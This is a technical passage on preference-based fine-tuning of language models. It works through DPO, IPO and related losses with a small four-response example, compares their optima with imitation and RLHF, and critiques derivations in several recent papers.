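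L_DPO = − E_(x,y_w,y_l)∼D [ log σ( β log [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] ) ]

Each β log(π / π_ref) term is an implicit reward, and the difference inside σ is the margin, m. The loss is the one used to train a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's output.

The term β log Z(x) cancels only because the loss compares two responses. A rating of B alone would leave it in the formula, and the learner would have to estimate it. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, dropping Z loses no generality. Adding the same constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy, and every family of rewards that differ only by such constants includes one that the implicit reward can represent. In the example, that one assigns 0.63 to B and −0.47 to the others.

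### The gradient of the DPO loss

The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to the margin is −σ(−m), which gives the gradient

∇L_DPO = − E [ β σ(−m) ( ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ) ]

The inner brackets contain the imitation gradient for the chosen response minus the imitation gradient for the rejected one. DPO therefore applies the imitation update to y_w and the reverse update to y_l, weighting both by β σ(−m).

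In the four-response example, the imitation gradients with respect to the logits are e_B − π for B and e_A − π for A. Subtracting the second from the first leaves e_B − e_A, because the current probabilities π cancel. When training begins, the policy and the reference are identical, so the margin m is zero and σ(−m) is 0.5. With β = 1, a DPO step of size 1 raises B's logit by 0.5 and lowers A's by 0.5.

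| Response | Before | After imitating B | After DPO on B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.238 | 0.234 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.536 | 0.477 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.145 | 0.193 |
| D | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.096 |

The two steps have nearly the same effect on A. They differ mainly in how much of B's gain comes from C and D, which together lose 0.074 in probability under imitation but only 0.011 under DPO. DPO also leaves C exactly twice as likely as D, whereas imitation reduces the ratio to 1.81. Under DPO, C and D become slightly less likely only because probabilities must add up to one. In a real network all responses share parameters, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of other responses, and even the chosen response can become less likely.

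The weight σ(−m) shrinks as the margin m grows. It is 0.73 at a margin of −1, 0.50 at 0, 0.27 at 1 and 0.05 at 3. DPO therefore concentrates on pairs with a negative margin, which the implicit reward puts in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weight and found that it could cause the language model to degenerate. A likely reason is that log π(y_l) has no lower limit, so training with a constant weight would keep lowering it.

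Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) write the gradient out token by token in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*. The coefficient is β σ(−m) for every token in the chosen response and −β σ(−m) for every token in the rejected response. If both responses open with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel exactly, because the preceding text is also the same. DPO therefore doesn't train the model on the shared opening, whereas imitating y_w would.

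Common words no longer cancel once the responses have diverged, because they follow different text. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, 69 frequent token types make up 55.1% of all response tokens. A reward model that scored only these tokens agreed with human preferences 51.7% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 67.8% for full responses. Saini and colleagues removed the frequent tokens from the margin but kept them in the text the model reads. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test judged by a language model, from 49.7% to 52.8%. This modest gain suggests that giving every token the same coefficient wastes some of the signal in a comparison.

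### What β and the reference policy do

In the DPO loss, β converts a change in probabilities into a margin. Suppose judges prefer B to A 75% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 1.10. To reach that margin at β = 1, the ratio of B's probability to A's has to triple, from 0.75 to 2.25. At β = 0.5 it has to grow ninefold, and at β = 0.1 it has to grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A smaller β allows much larger changes, but it makes the first steps smaller because β also multiplies the gradient. In the example, the first step would move the two logits by 0.05 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.5 at β = 1.

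DPO measures each pair's margin relative to the reference policy, so the margin starts at zero whether the model already favours the chosen response or gives it a thousandth of the rejected one's probability. In the example, a preference for D over A would produce the same first push of 0.5 on each logit as the preference for B over A, although D is only a third as likely as B. The size of each later push depends on how far training has already moved the pair. In imitation, the push on a demonstrated response depends instead on how likely that response already is.

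DPO, like RLHF, usually uses the SFT model as its reference (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). If the SFT model that wrote the responses isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference model to imitate the chosen responses, which makes it more like the model that wrote them. Either way, DPO starts from a model already trained by imitation. When the SFT model wrote the preference pairs, DPO also trains on continuations of the model's own text, including its mistakes, which demonstrations do not provide.

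### Labels that never disagree

When judges sometimes disagree, training on the DPO loss stops at a finite margin. Let p be the share of judges who prefer B to A, and let m be B's margin over A. Averaged over the judges' labels, the derivative of the loss with respect to m is σ(m) − p, where σ(m) is the model's predicted probability that B wins. Imitation gives a derivative of the same form, with demonstrations in place of the judges' choices. Training stops when the predicted probability equals p, which happens at m = log[p / (1 − p)]. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that the loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the preference.

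If every label favours B, p is 1 and the log-odds are infinite, so no finite margin is large enough. This is common, because a pair with a single label can't contain disagreement, and even repeated labels may all agree by chance. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a response that 80% of people prefer. Three independent labels will all favour it 51% of the time, and when they do, the policy that minimises the DPO loss on those labels gives the other response a probability of zero.

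In that case β no longer limits the change, because any positive β multiplied by an infinite log-ratio gives an infinite margin. The penalty for leaving the reference policy was supposed to prevent extreme policies, but it has no effect on where the loss is lowest.

An ordinary training run won't get that far. Because the weight shrinks, 1,000 steps of size 1 on the preference for B over A would bring the margin to only about 7.6. The final margin then depends on when training stops, not on anything in the preference data. A network also has to fit many similar pairs with the same parameters, so conflicting labels on different prompts may limit the margin somewhat.

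The same labels would also drive a reward model's rewards to infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that standard RLHF is less affected because, in practice, developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and its rewards stay finite. The KL penalty can then still constrain the policy as it optimises those rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

### A finite target for the margin

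Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) as a remedy. IPO maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy μ, minus the KL penalty. Unlike a reward that can grow without limit, this probability can't exceed one, which limits what the policy can gain by becoming more extreme. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(p / β), where p is that response's probability of winning, and then rescales. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also gives this solution. The log-ratio between two responses can therefore differ from its value under the reference policy by at most 1 / β.

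To train on pairs, let h be the change in the log-ratio between the chosen and rejected responses, so that the margin m is β · h. IPO gives a win the value 1 / β and a loss the value 0, and fits h to these values by least squares. Every pair counts once in each order, which produces the two terms

( h − 1/β )² + ( −h − 0 )²

Their sum is lowest halfway between 0 and 1 / β. Up to a constant and a factor of two, it equals the IPO loss:

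L_IPO = E_(x,y_w,y_l)∼D [ ( h − 1 / (2β) )² ]

The target for the margin is thus 1/2. If h exceeds its target, the gradient changes sign and reduces the margin between the two responses, which the DPO gradient for a single label never does. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) points out that this derivation doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model.

The table shows the margin at which each loss is lowest for a single pair considered by itself.

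| Judges who prefer B to A | DPO margin | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

In the example, if the labels were unanimous and β were 1, IPO would raise the ratio of B to A from 0.75 to 1.24. If β were 0.1, IPO would multiply the ratio by 148, so β still determines how far the policy moves.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for aiming for the same margin in every pair, which is too much when the responses are almost equally good and too little when one is far better. With one label per pair, the data isn't enough to tell which case applies, so DPO has no real advantage over IPO in these cases unless similar pairs or a reward model supply the missing information.

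The original evidence that IPO avoids overfitting comes from artificial problems with only a few possible actions. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results with IPO than with DPO on chatbot benchmarks. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, IPO won 21.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO won 24.6%. A finite optimum therefore does not guarantee a better chatbot, at least at the settings tested.

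IPO is also a relative method. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that both IPO and DPO control the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far either probability moves from the reference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the rejected response can remain more likely than the chosen one even when the IPO loss is zero, because IPO adds only a fixed amount to the reference's log-ratio. At β = 0.1, this happens when the reference policy makes the rejected response more than 148 times as likely as the chosen one.

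### Does the derivation hide an assumption?

Yang and colleagues argue that a similar problem undermines the derivation of DPO itself. They claim that it assumes the policy that is best under the RLHF objective gives every chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The closed-form solution implies that

log [ π_r(y_w | x) / π_r(y_l | x) ] = log [ π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] + ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β

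If the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, the reward term can't outweigh that preference, and the assumption fails. According to the paper's central theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the assumption holds for every pair in the data.

In the example with four responses, suppose judges prefer D to A 75% of the time and β is 1. D starts out a quarter as likely as A. The reward difference of 1.10 triples that ratio, so D is still only three quarters as likely as A under the RLHF-optimal policy, and the assumption fails. DPO's loss on this pair is lowest when σ(m) is 0.75, which means a margin of 1.10, so DPO also raises the ratio to three quarters. The two methods agree on this pair even though the supposedly necessary assumption does not hold.

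The derivation doesn't need that condition, because it uses the difference between two implicit rewards, and the formula for that difference is true whichever response is more likely. The Bradley–Terry model requires the better response to gain relative to the reference, but not to end up more likely than the worse one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution is valid either way, and say that the assumption is instead needed for the two objectives to be equivalent.

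Their proof of that claim has a gap. It starts from the RLHF-optimal policy and shows that making the chosen response slightly more likely relative to the rejected one lowers the DPO loss. But the proof includes only the labels that favour the chosen response. In the example, increasing the margin from 1.10 to 2.10 reduces the loss on those labels from 0.29 to 0.12. When the 25% of labels that favour A are included, the same increase raises the average loss from 0.56 to 0.64.

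This step of the proof also doesn't depend on the assumption having failed. The same argument would work for any pair, including those that satisfy the assumption, and would then contradict the other half of the theorem. It actually shows that one-sided labels give DPO no finite target, a problem Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already described. They also prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy under the Bradley–Terry model, without any condition on which response the reference favours. In a later proof in their appendix, Yang and colleagues even derive the same optimal log-ratio for DPO as for RLHF.

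The paper is right that DPO can achieve its own objective and still leave the rejected response more likely than the chosen one. Wills and colleagues also note that the chosen response can gain on the rejected one, relative to the reference model, without becoming the more likely of the two. But RLHF has this property too, as Yang and colleagues themselves say. Both methods adjust the reference policy by relative amounts. Neither objective requires the chosen response to be more likely than the rejected one, which would be an absolute condition on the policy.

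They report that 45.5% of preference pairs violate the assumption for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure mostly reflects the reference policy, whose log-ratios have a standard deviation of 46.69. The reward contributes only 0.20 on average, too little to change the order of most pairs. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in length and wording, since the log-probability of a response is a sum over all its tokens. At β = 0.1, an average contribution of 0.20 implies an average reward gap of 0.02, at which Bradley–Terry judges would choose the better response only about 50.5% of the time. The reward scores are therefore probably not on the scale the theory requires, and 45.5% is at best a rough estimate.

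DPO can still be very slow to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. If the rejected response starts ahead by 46.69 in log-probability, the two become equally likely only at a margin of 4.67, where the weight σ(−m) has fallen below 1%. Yang and colleagues propose a modified loss, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which subtracts a positive quantity from the margin and so keeps the weight higher for longer.

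In their experiments, CPO won 25.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, close to DPO's 24.6%, and 32.6% on the harder Arena-Hard test, where DPO won 28.9%. The gap widened when they deliberately worsened the reference policy by first training it to imitate rejected responses from 20% of the data. CPO then won 27.6% and DPO 17.2%, after correcting for length.

These results support using a larger margin when the reference is poor, but they do not confirm the theorem. In a more direct test, they replaced every negative log-ratio in the reference with zero, which removes the supposed flaw and leaves the rest of DPO unchanged. That version's length-corrected win rate was 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge, so most of CPO's advantage over it must come from something other than removing the flaw.

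The derivation relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which can fail. If judges prefer B to A 75% of the time and A to C 75% of the time, the reward differences add up, so the model requires that they prefer B to C 90% of the time. If they prefer B to C only 80% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three results, even though the order of the responses is consistent. Wills and colleagues measure the size of such mismatches over all triples of responses and prove that a larger network can't remove the error they cause. A separate reward model of the usual kind has the same limitation, because it also gives each response a single number.

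## When the two losses lead to the same model

In the four-response example, imitating B and preferring B to A produced different models after a single step. Further training could still make the two models the same, in which case demonstrations and comparisons would be interchangeable given enough of either. To find out whether it does, we can assume that data is unlimited and that the model can represent any distribution over responses, so the result depends only on the loss and the source of the data.

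### What each loss reaches

Imitation is the simpler case. As we saw from its gradient, training stops when π equals q, the distribution of responses in the data, regardless of where the model started.

For DPO, let P(y, y′) be the probability that a pair in the data has y as the chosen response and y′ as the rejected one. The loss is again lowest when the margin equals the log-odds, here the log-odds that y rather than y′ is the chosen one:

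β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − β log [ π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x) ] = log [ P(y, y′) / P(y′, y) ]

The left side is a number for y minus a number for y′. A policy can satisfy the equation for all pairs only if the right side also has this form. Two common ways of collecting data guarantee this.

If a Bradley–Terry judge labels the pairs, the log-odds that it prefers y to y′ are r(x, y) − r(x, y′), so β log(π / π_ref) must equal the reward plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The policy is therefore π_ref exp(r / β) / Z, which is also the RLHF optimum for the judge's rewards. The choice of pairs doesn't change this result, as long as chains of comparisons link all the responses, but it does affect how many labels are needed to approach it. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating many responses per prompt,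 which is cheap, and paying people to label only the most informative pairs. It also proves upper and lower bounds on how far the resulting DPO policy falls short of the best one. Both bounds depend on the choice of pairs only through a single matrix, which measures how well the labels determine the parameters that affect the policy's performance.

The other way needs no judge. Someone takes the chosen responses from a source p_w and the rejected ones, independently, from a source p_l, for example a group of experts and the model itself. Then P(y, y′) is p_w(y) · p_l(y′), and the log-odds are

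log [ p_w(y) / p_l(y) ] − log [ p_w(y′) / p_l(y′) ]

The logarithm of p_w / p_l takes the place of the reward, and the optimal policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [ p_w(y | x) / p_l(y | x) ]^(1/β)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one". If β is 1 and p_l is the reference policy, π_ref cancels and only p_w remains. In this case DPO reaches exactly the distribution that imitating the chosen responses would reach.

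Both conditions are necessary. If p_l is the reference policy but β is not 1, the optimum is proportional to p_w^(1/β) · π_ref^(1−1/β). Suppose the chosen source gives B 70% of the time and the reference policy gives it 50% of the time, with A making up the rest. The optimal policy then gives B 60% of the time at β = 2 and 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1. Researchers usually set β to 0.1 or less, so the optimum of an ordinary DPO run on such pairs is not the chosen source's distribution.

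### Imitating the winners of a comparison

Now suppose a model gives A and B with equal probability, and a judge prefers B to A 90% of the time. We sample two responses at a time from the model and ask the judge to choose. A quarter of the pairs contain B twice, a quarter contain A twice, and half contain both. The chosen response is therefore B in 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70 of the pairs, and a model that imitates the chosen responses will give B a probability of 0.70.

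A pair of identical responses has no effect on DPO training, because the margin between them is always zero. In pairs with one A and one B, the odds are nine to one that B is preferred. If β = 1 and the model starts out equally likely to produce A or B, DPO trains it to produce B with probability 0.90.

Imitation falls short because the number of times B wins depends on how often the model samples it, as well as on how good it is. Each pair has two places, so a response with probability π_ref(y) fills an average of 2 · π_ref(y) places per pair. Even if it always wins, its share of the chosen responses can't exceed twice its original probability. The exact limit is lower, 0.75 for B, because a pair with two copies of the response has only one winner.

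If we discarded the identical pairs in this small example, imitation would also give 0.90. But a real model rarely writes the same long response twice, so discarding identical pairs would hardly help a rare response. Suppose a response starts with a probability of 0.1% and beats every other response 90% of the time. Imitating the winners raises its probability to 0.18%. DPO raises it to 0.89% at β = 1, and to over 99.9% at β = 0.1. We would have to repeatedly sample new pairs from the updated model, have them judged and imitate the winners to get that far by imitation. Even if the judge always picked this response, it would take ten rounds to raise its probability from 0.1% to above 50%.

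The gap narrows when the judge compares more candidates at once. Suppose the judge in the A and B example picks the best of K responses according to the Plackett–Luce model. A model trained to imitate the winners gives B a probability of 0.70 when K is 2, 0.83 when K is 4 and 0.88 when K is 8, and this probability approaches 0.90 as K grows. When K is large enough, a winner is in effect a demonstration by someone who shares the judge's preferences but can choose only from responses the model can write.

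The result of DPO also depends on the rejected responses paired with the chosen ones. In the table, the chosen responses stay the same, with 70% of them B, and only the rejected responses change.

| Rejected response | Share of B among the rejected responses | Probability of B after DPO with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| the loser of the same comparison | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| the loser of another comparison, picked at random | 0.30 | 0.84 |
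| a new sample from the original model | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The top two rows contain the same responses. Shuffling the losers removes only the information about which response lost to which, and this lowers the result by six percentage points. In the bottom row, DPO only imitates.

### Is learning from comparisons a form of imitation?

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue that RLHF implicitly imitates the chosen responses. They begin with a policy defined by a reward, π_r = π_ref exp(r) / Z, and look for the reward that makes this policy imitate the chosen responses best. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on the reward, the loss for one chosen response is

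−r(x, y_w) + log Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y))

The sum covers every possible response, so it can't be computed. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace π_ref inside it with a distribution that puts half its probability on y_w and half on y_l. Apart from a constant, the loss then becomes −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), which is the Bradley–Terry loss for training a reward model. The reinforcement learning stage fits the final policy to π_r by minimizing the reverse KL divergence. Xiao and colleagues conclude that, with β = 1, this policy matches the distribution of the chosen responses, and that SFT on those responses and RLHF should in theory have the same optimum.

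The replacement changes which model minimises the loss. With the judged pairs of A and B, the original loss is lowest when π_r gives B a probability of 0.70, and the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when π_r gives it 0.90. Both figures are for unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so more data or better optimisation would not close the gap. Two responses are a very small sample for estimating a sum over all responses, and collecting more pairs doesn't improve the estimate, because the loss takes the logarithm separately for each pair. Only more candidates per judgment would help, as in the best-of-K calculation.

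The conclusion does hold if the rejected responses are new samples from the reference policy, as in the bottom row of the table. Xiao and colleagues make this assumption later in the paper, when they derive DPO from contrastive predictive coding, a method that trains a model to tell a real sample from a decoy. But they also describe the usual data as pairs of responses sampled from the reference policy and then judged. The losers of such comparisons differ from typical samples. In the example, B makes up 30% of the losers but 50% of the model's responses.

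That derivation also has a problem with β. Its steps lead to the DPO loss with β = 1, but the final formula contains an arbitrary β. For any value other than 1, the optimum is no longer the distribution of the chosen responses. The paper's DPO baseline used β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. DPO is therefore a special case of imitation only under conditions that these experiments did not meet.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a new method, Direct Imitation Learning (DIL), which doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model. Its main version estimates the ratio between the chosen source and the reference policy by least squares:

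L_DIL = E_(x,y_w,y_l)∼D [ −π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) + ½ ( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )² ]

When the rejected responses are new samples from the reference policy, this loss is lowest at π = p_w, as intended. On the judged pairs of A and B, it is lowest when B's probability is 0.90. So on this data DIL doesn't imitate the chosen responses either, and gives the same result as DPO. The results match exactly only because there are two equally likely responses.

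In the paper's experiments, Llama-3-8B scored 49.0% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems, after DIL, compared with 46.3% after SFT and 38.7% after DPO. On a summarisation task with a smaller model, GPT-4 preferred DIL's summaries to the dataset's chosen ones 60.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for DPO. These results support DIL as a training method, but they are weak evidence for the theory behind it, because the experiments used the average log-probability per token instead of the log-probability of the whole response. The resulting ratios no longer compare two probability distributions.

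### Is imitation a form of reward learning?

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, approach the connection from the other side and present SFT as a way of learning a reward. They look for the policy that minimises

D_f(π, q) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where q is the demonstrators' distribution and D_f is an f-divergence. The f-divergences are a family of measures of the difference between two distributions, each defined by a convex function f. Every such function has a convex conjugate, f*(t) = max_u [ u · t − f(u) ], which makes it possible to rewrite the problem as a search over rewards. For each reward r, the best policy is again π_ref exp(r / β) / Z.

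Wang and colleagues then choose total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities, and take its conjugate to be f*(t) = t. Every term except β log π(y | x) on the demonstrations then becomes a constant, which leaves the SFT objective.

The weak point is the conjugate for total variation, which the paper's appendix lists as f*(t) = t without restricting t to the interval from −½ to ½. For total variation, f(u) = ½ |u − 1|. When t is between −½ and ½, u · t − f(u) is largest at u = 1, so f*(t) = t. When t is above ½, the expression grows without limit as u increases, so f*(t) is infinite.

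The interval confines the reward to between −½ and ½, so the log-ratio between two responses can move at most 1 / β from its value under the reference policy, the same limit as in IPO. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equal probability, and 90% of demonstrators write B. SFT gives B a probability of 0.90. The total variation objective with β = 1 stops at 0.73, where the log-ratio has moved by its limit of 1. With β = 0.1 the limit is 10, and the objective also reaches 0.90. The two objectives therefore agree only if β is small enough for the demonstrators' distribution to lie within the limit.

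We can repair the derivation by using the f whose conjugate is t everywhere. This f is zero at u = 1 and infinite everywhere else, so it allows no difference between the policy and the demonstrators. The repaired argument is valid, but it only confirms that SFT aims to match the demonstrators exactly.

Wang and colleagues claim more broadly that SFT and DPO both search the space of policies that are optimal for some reward. This is true of any training method, because every policy that gives each possible response nonzero probability is optimal for the reward β log(π / π_ref), even if it was trained on random text. SFT and DPO can therefore search the same space and still produce different models.

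The paper's most useful result is that lowering the SFT learning rate improves the model after DPO. The KL term contributes nothing to the SFT gradient, so Wang and colleagues reasoned that SFT moves the model too far from its starting point, and they lowered the learning rate to compensate. For Mistral-7B, reducing it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ hardly improved the SFT model itself, whose length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 5.7% to 6.7%. But the win rate after DPO rose from 15.6% to 21.5%, a relative gain of 38%, which is more than the 25% the paper reports. For Llama-3-8B, the win rate after DPO rose from 17.3% to 19.4%.

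This is good evidence that the best SFT model is not always the best starting point for DPO. It is weaker evidence for the theory, since any explanation in which heavy SFT harms later training would predict the same result. Other researchers had released the baseline checkpoints, so the learning rate may not be the only difference. The smaller learning rate also didn't always help. When Mistral-7B was trained with SimPO, a preference loss that uses no reference policy, its Arena-Hard win rate fell from 22.6% to 14.9%.

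In another experiment, they split the SFT data and the preference data into four parts each and alternated between the two losses. The win rate was 11.9% after the second DPO stage, 4.8% after the next SFT stage, 13.3% after the third DPO stage and 5.1% after the last SFT stage. If the two losses had the same optimum on this data, the SFT stages should not have undone DPO's progress. However, the usual demonstrations and preference pairs in these experiments come from different datasets, so there was little reason to expect a common optimum.

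### Responses that nobody compared

Real datasets leave out most of the responses a model could give, which affects the two losses differently even when the conditions for equal optima hold. In the four-response example, suppose we have unlimited comparisons of A and B, with B preferred 75% of the time, and none that involve C or D. At β = 1, the DPO loss is then minimized by any policy that makes B 2.25 times as likely as A, whatever probabilities it gives C and D. Both policies in the table do this, so they have the same DPO loss.

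| Response | Reference policy | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.5625 | 0.009 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.980 |
| D | 0.100 | 0.0625 | 0.007 |

Policy 2 almost always gives C, which nobody has judged. Training that adjusts four separate logits would not produce this policy, but a real network shares parameters across responses, so the probability of C can drift while the preference loss stays low. Imitation prevents this drift because it lowers the probability of every response that nobody demonstrated. Its drawback is that it also lowers the probability of good responses that no demonstrator happened to write.

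Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, make the problem precise with the concept of coverage, which is the extent to which the training data includes the responses a policy could give. They assume that the pairs come from the reference policy. Global coverage means that there is a constant C_glo such that, for every policy, prompt and response,

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo

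In the four-response example, C_glo is 10, because a policy could always respond with D, which has probability 0.10 under the reference policy. The constant is far larger for real text, exceeding 10³⁰ for a 100-token response in which each token has probability one half. Local coverage sets the same kind of limit, but only for policies whose reverse KL from the reference policy is below a chosen value.

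Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to be sure of finding the best policy, whereas local coverage is enough for RLHF with online reinforcement learning. The difference arises because RLHF samples responses from the policy during training, so it can measure the reverse KL and penalise it. Policy 2 has a reverse KL of 1.49, ten times that of policy 1, so RLHF would penalise it more. DPO never samples from the policy, and the policy it produces can have an infinite reverse KL.

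The guarantee for RLHF is also useful only if the constant for local coverage stays reasonably small. A finite constant always exists, but it can grow exponentially with the permitted KL. Song and colleagues also tested a remedy called Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which trains on preference pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on new samples from the policy. It outperformed DPO in summarisation and on general chat benchmarks, which suggests that the missing penalty matters in practice.

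### Targets the model cannot match

Even if the data covers everything, a model with limited capacity may be unable to match its target, and the direction of the KL divergence then affects the quality of the model's answers. Suppose the target gives two good answers, B and C, a probability of 48% each, and two poor answers, A and D, 2% each. The model can represent only two policies: one that gives all four answers equal probability, and one that gives B 97% and each of the others 1%.

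| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Share of poor answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 on each response | 0.53 | 0.94 | 50% |
| 0.97 on B, 0.01 on each of the others | 1.55 | 0.63 | 2% |

Forward KL, which SFT minimises, is lower for the even spread, although half of that policy's answers are poor. Reverse KL is lower for the policy that concentrates on B, which rarely gives a poor answer but leaves out C, an equally good one. Mass-covering (also called mode-covering) training therefore preserves variety but lowers average quality, and mode-seeking training does the opposite. Xiao and colleagues use this difference to explain why RLHF usually works better than SFT. Users see one answer at a time, so they notice a bad answer more readily than a missing alternative.

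This explanation fits RLHF better than it fits DPO. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF minimises a forward KL when it fits the reward model to the labels, and a reverse KL only when it fits the policy to that reward model. DPO fits the policy directly to the labels, so it minimises only a forward KL. A small β can still make a DPO policy highly concentrated, because it makes the target itself more concentrated.

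### Why a reward model can still help

Swamy and colleagues ask why RLHF tends to beat DPO when both learn from the same comparisons. A reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the labels it was trained on, and sampling responses from the policy adds none. They prove that the two methods have the same set of optimal policies if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the model can represent the optimal policy. Similarly, they prove that in imitation learning, using the model's own samples as rejected responses leaves the average SFT gradient unchanged.

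The first result holds however poor the coverage is. This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, but comparisons of A and B don't constrain the reward of C either. A reward model that scores C 5.1 points above B still fits the labels, and at β = 1, RLHF with that reward model would produce policy 2. The KL penalty protects RLHF from poor coverage only if the reward model doesn't give such extreme scores to responses missing from its training data.

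To look for the cause of the gap, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO in both arms, so that the optimiser would not be a factor, and kept the starting model, settings and number of training steps the same. The offline arm trained on the human comparisons. In the online arm, a reward model trained on those same comparisons ranked 25 new summaries per post, and DPO trained on the best and worst of them. GPT-4o preferred the summaries from the online arm. Online training even improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human labels.

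Several explanations did poorly in further tests. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that the extra samples helped simply by making optimisation easier. The gain also doesn't seem to depend on reward models benefiting more from varied data, because online training still improved the offline DPO model when every comparison came from the SFT model's own summaries. However, the reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than policies trained on the same comparisons, and they were better at picking good summaries from a large batch.

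Swamy and colleagues attribute this to a generation-verification gap: it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. In their maze example, a reward model only needs to learn that a route must reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell. If a simple reward explains the comparisons, the reward model can find it from relatively few examples, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards. DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the labels but are not optimal for any simple reward.

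The reward model and the policy in these experiments were the same kind of network and equally flexible, so the argument relies on neural networks learning simple functions from fewer examples. The argument has some indirect support. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better, as one would expect if judging summaries were a fairly simple task. Swamy and colleagues claim only that this hypothesis has the least evidence against it.

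Their experiments compare two ways of using preferences, and do not compare preferences with demonstrations. But the reasoning also applies to SFT, which trains a policy directly and so must learn the harder task of producing answers. The same reasoning is an old argument for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations and then trains a policy to maximise it. So part of RLHF's advantage over imitation may come from learning a reward first, which could also be done with demonstrations.

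## Why preferred responses can become less likely under DPO

In actual DPO training runs, the chosen responses often become less likely than they were before training, even as the loss falls and the margin grows. DPO's well-defined end point, which assumes unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, gives no sign of this drop. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the drop likelihood displacement. They describe it as benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and as catastrophic if they are much worse.

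### The same loss for a rise and a fall

Suppose we train the four-response model to prefer B to A, with β = 1. The table shows two policies that training might produce.

| | Before training | B rises | B falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.240 | 0.050 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.480 | 0.100 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.187 | 0.200 |
| D | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.650 |
| DPO loss for B over A | 0.693 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
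| Imitation loss for B | 1.20 | 0.73 | 2.30 |

As in the earlier example of responses that nobody compared, the two new policies have the same DPO loss because they have the same ratio of B's probability to A's. This ratio is 2, so the margin is log(2 / 0.75), or 0.98. But the policy in the last column produces B a third as often as before, and only the imitation loss reflects this drop.

### When the chosen response falls

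Whether training leads to the second policy depends on the gradients. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(y_w | x) and log π(y_l | x) with respect to all the model's parameters. A DPO step of size η changes the parameters by η β σ(−m) (g_w − g_l). If the step is small, the log-likelihood of the chosen response changes by the inner product of g_w with that step:

Δ log π(y_w | x) ≈ η β σ(−m) ( ‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ )

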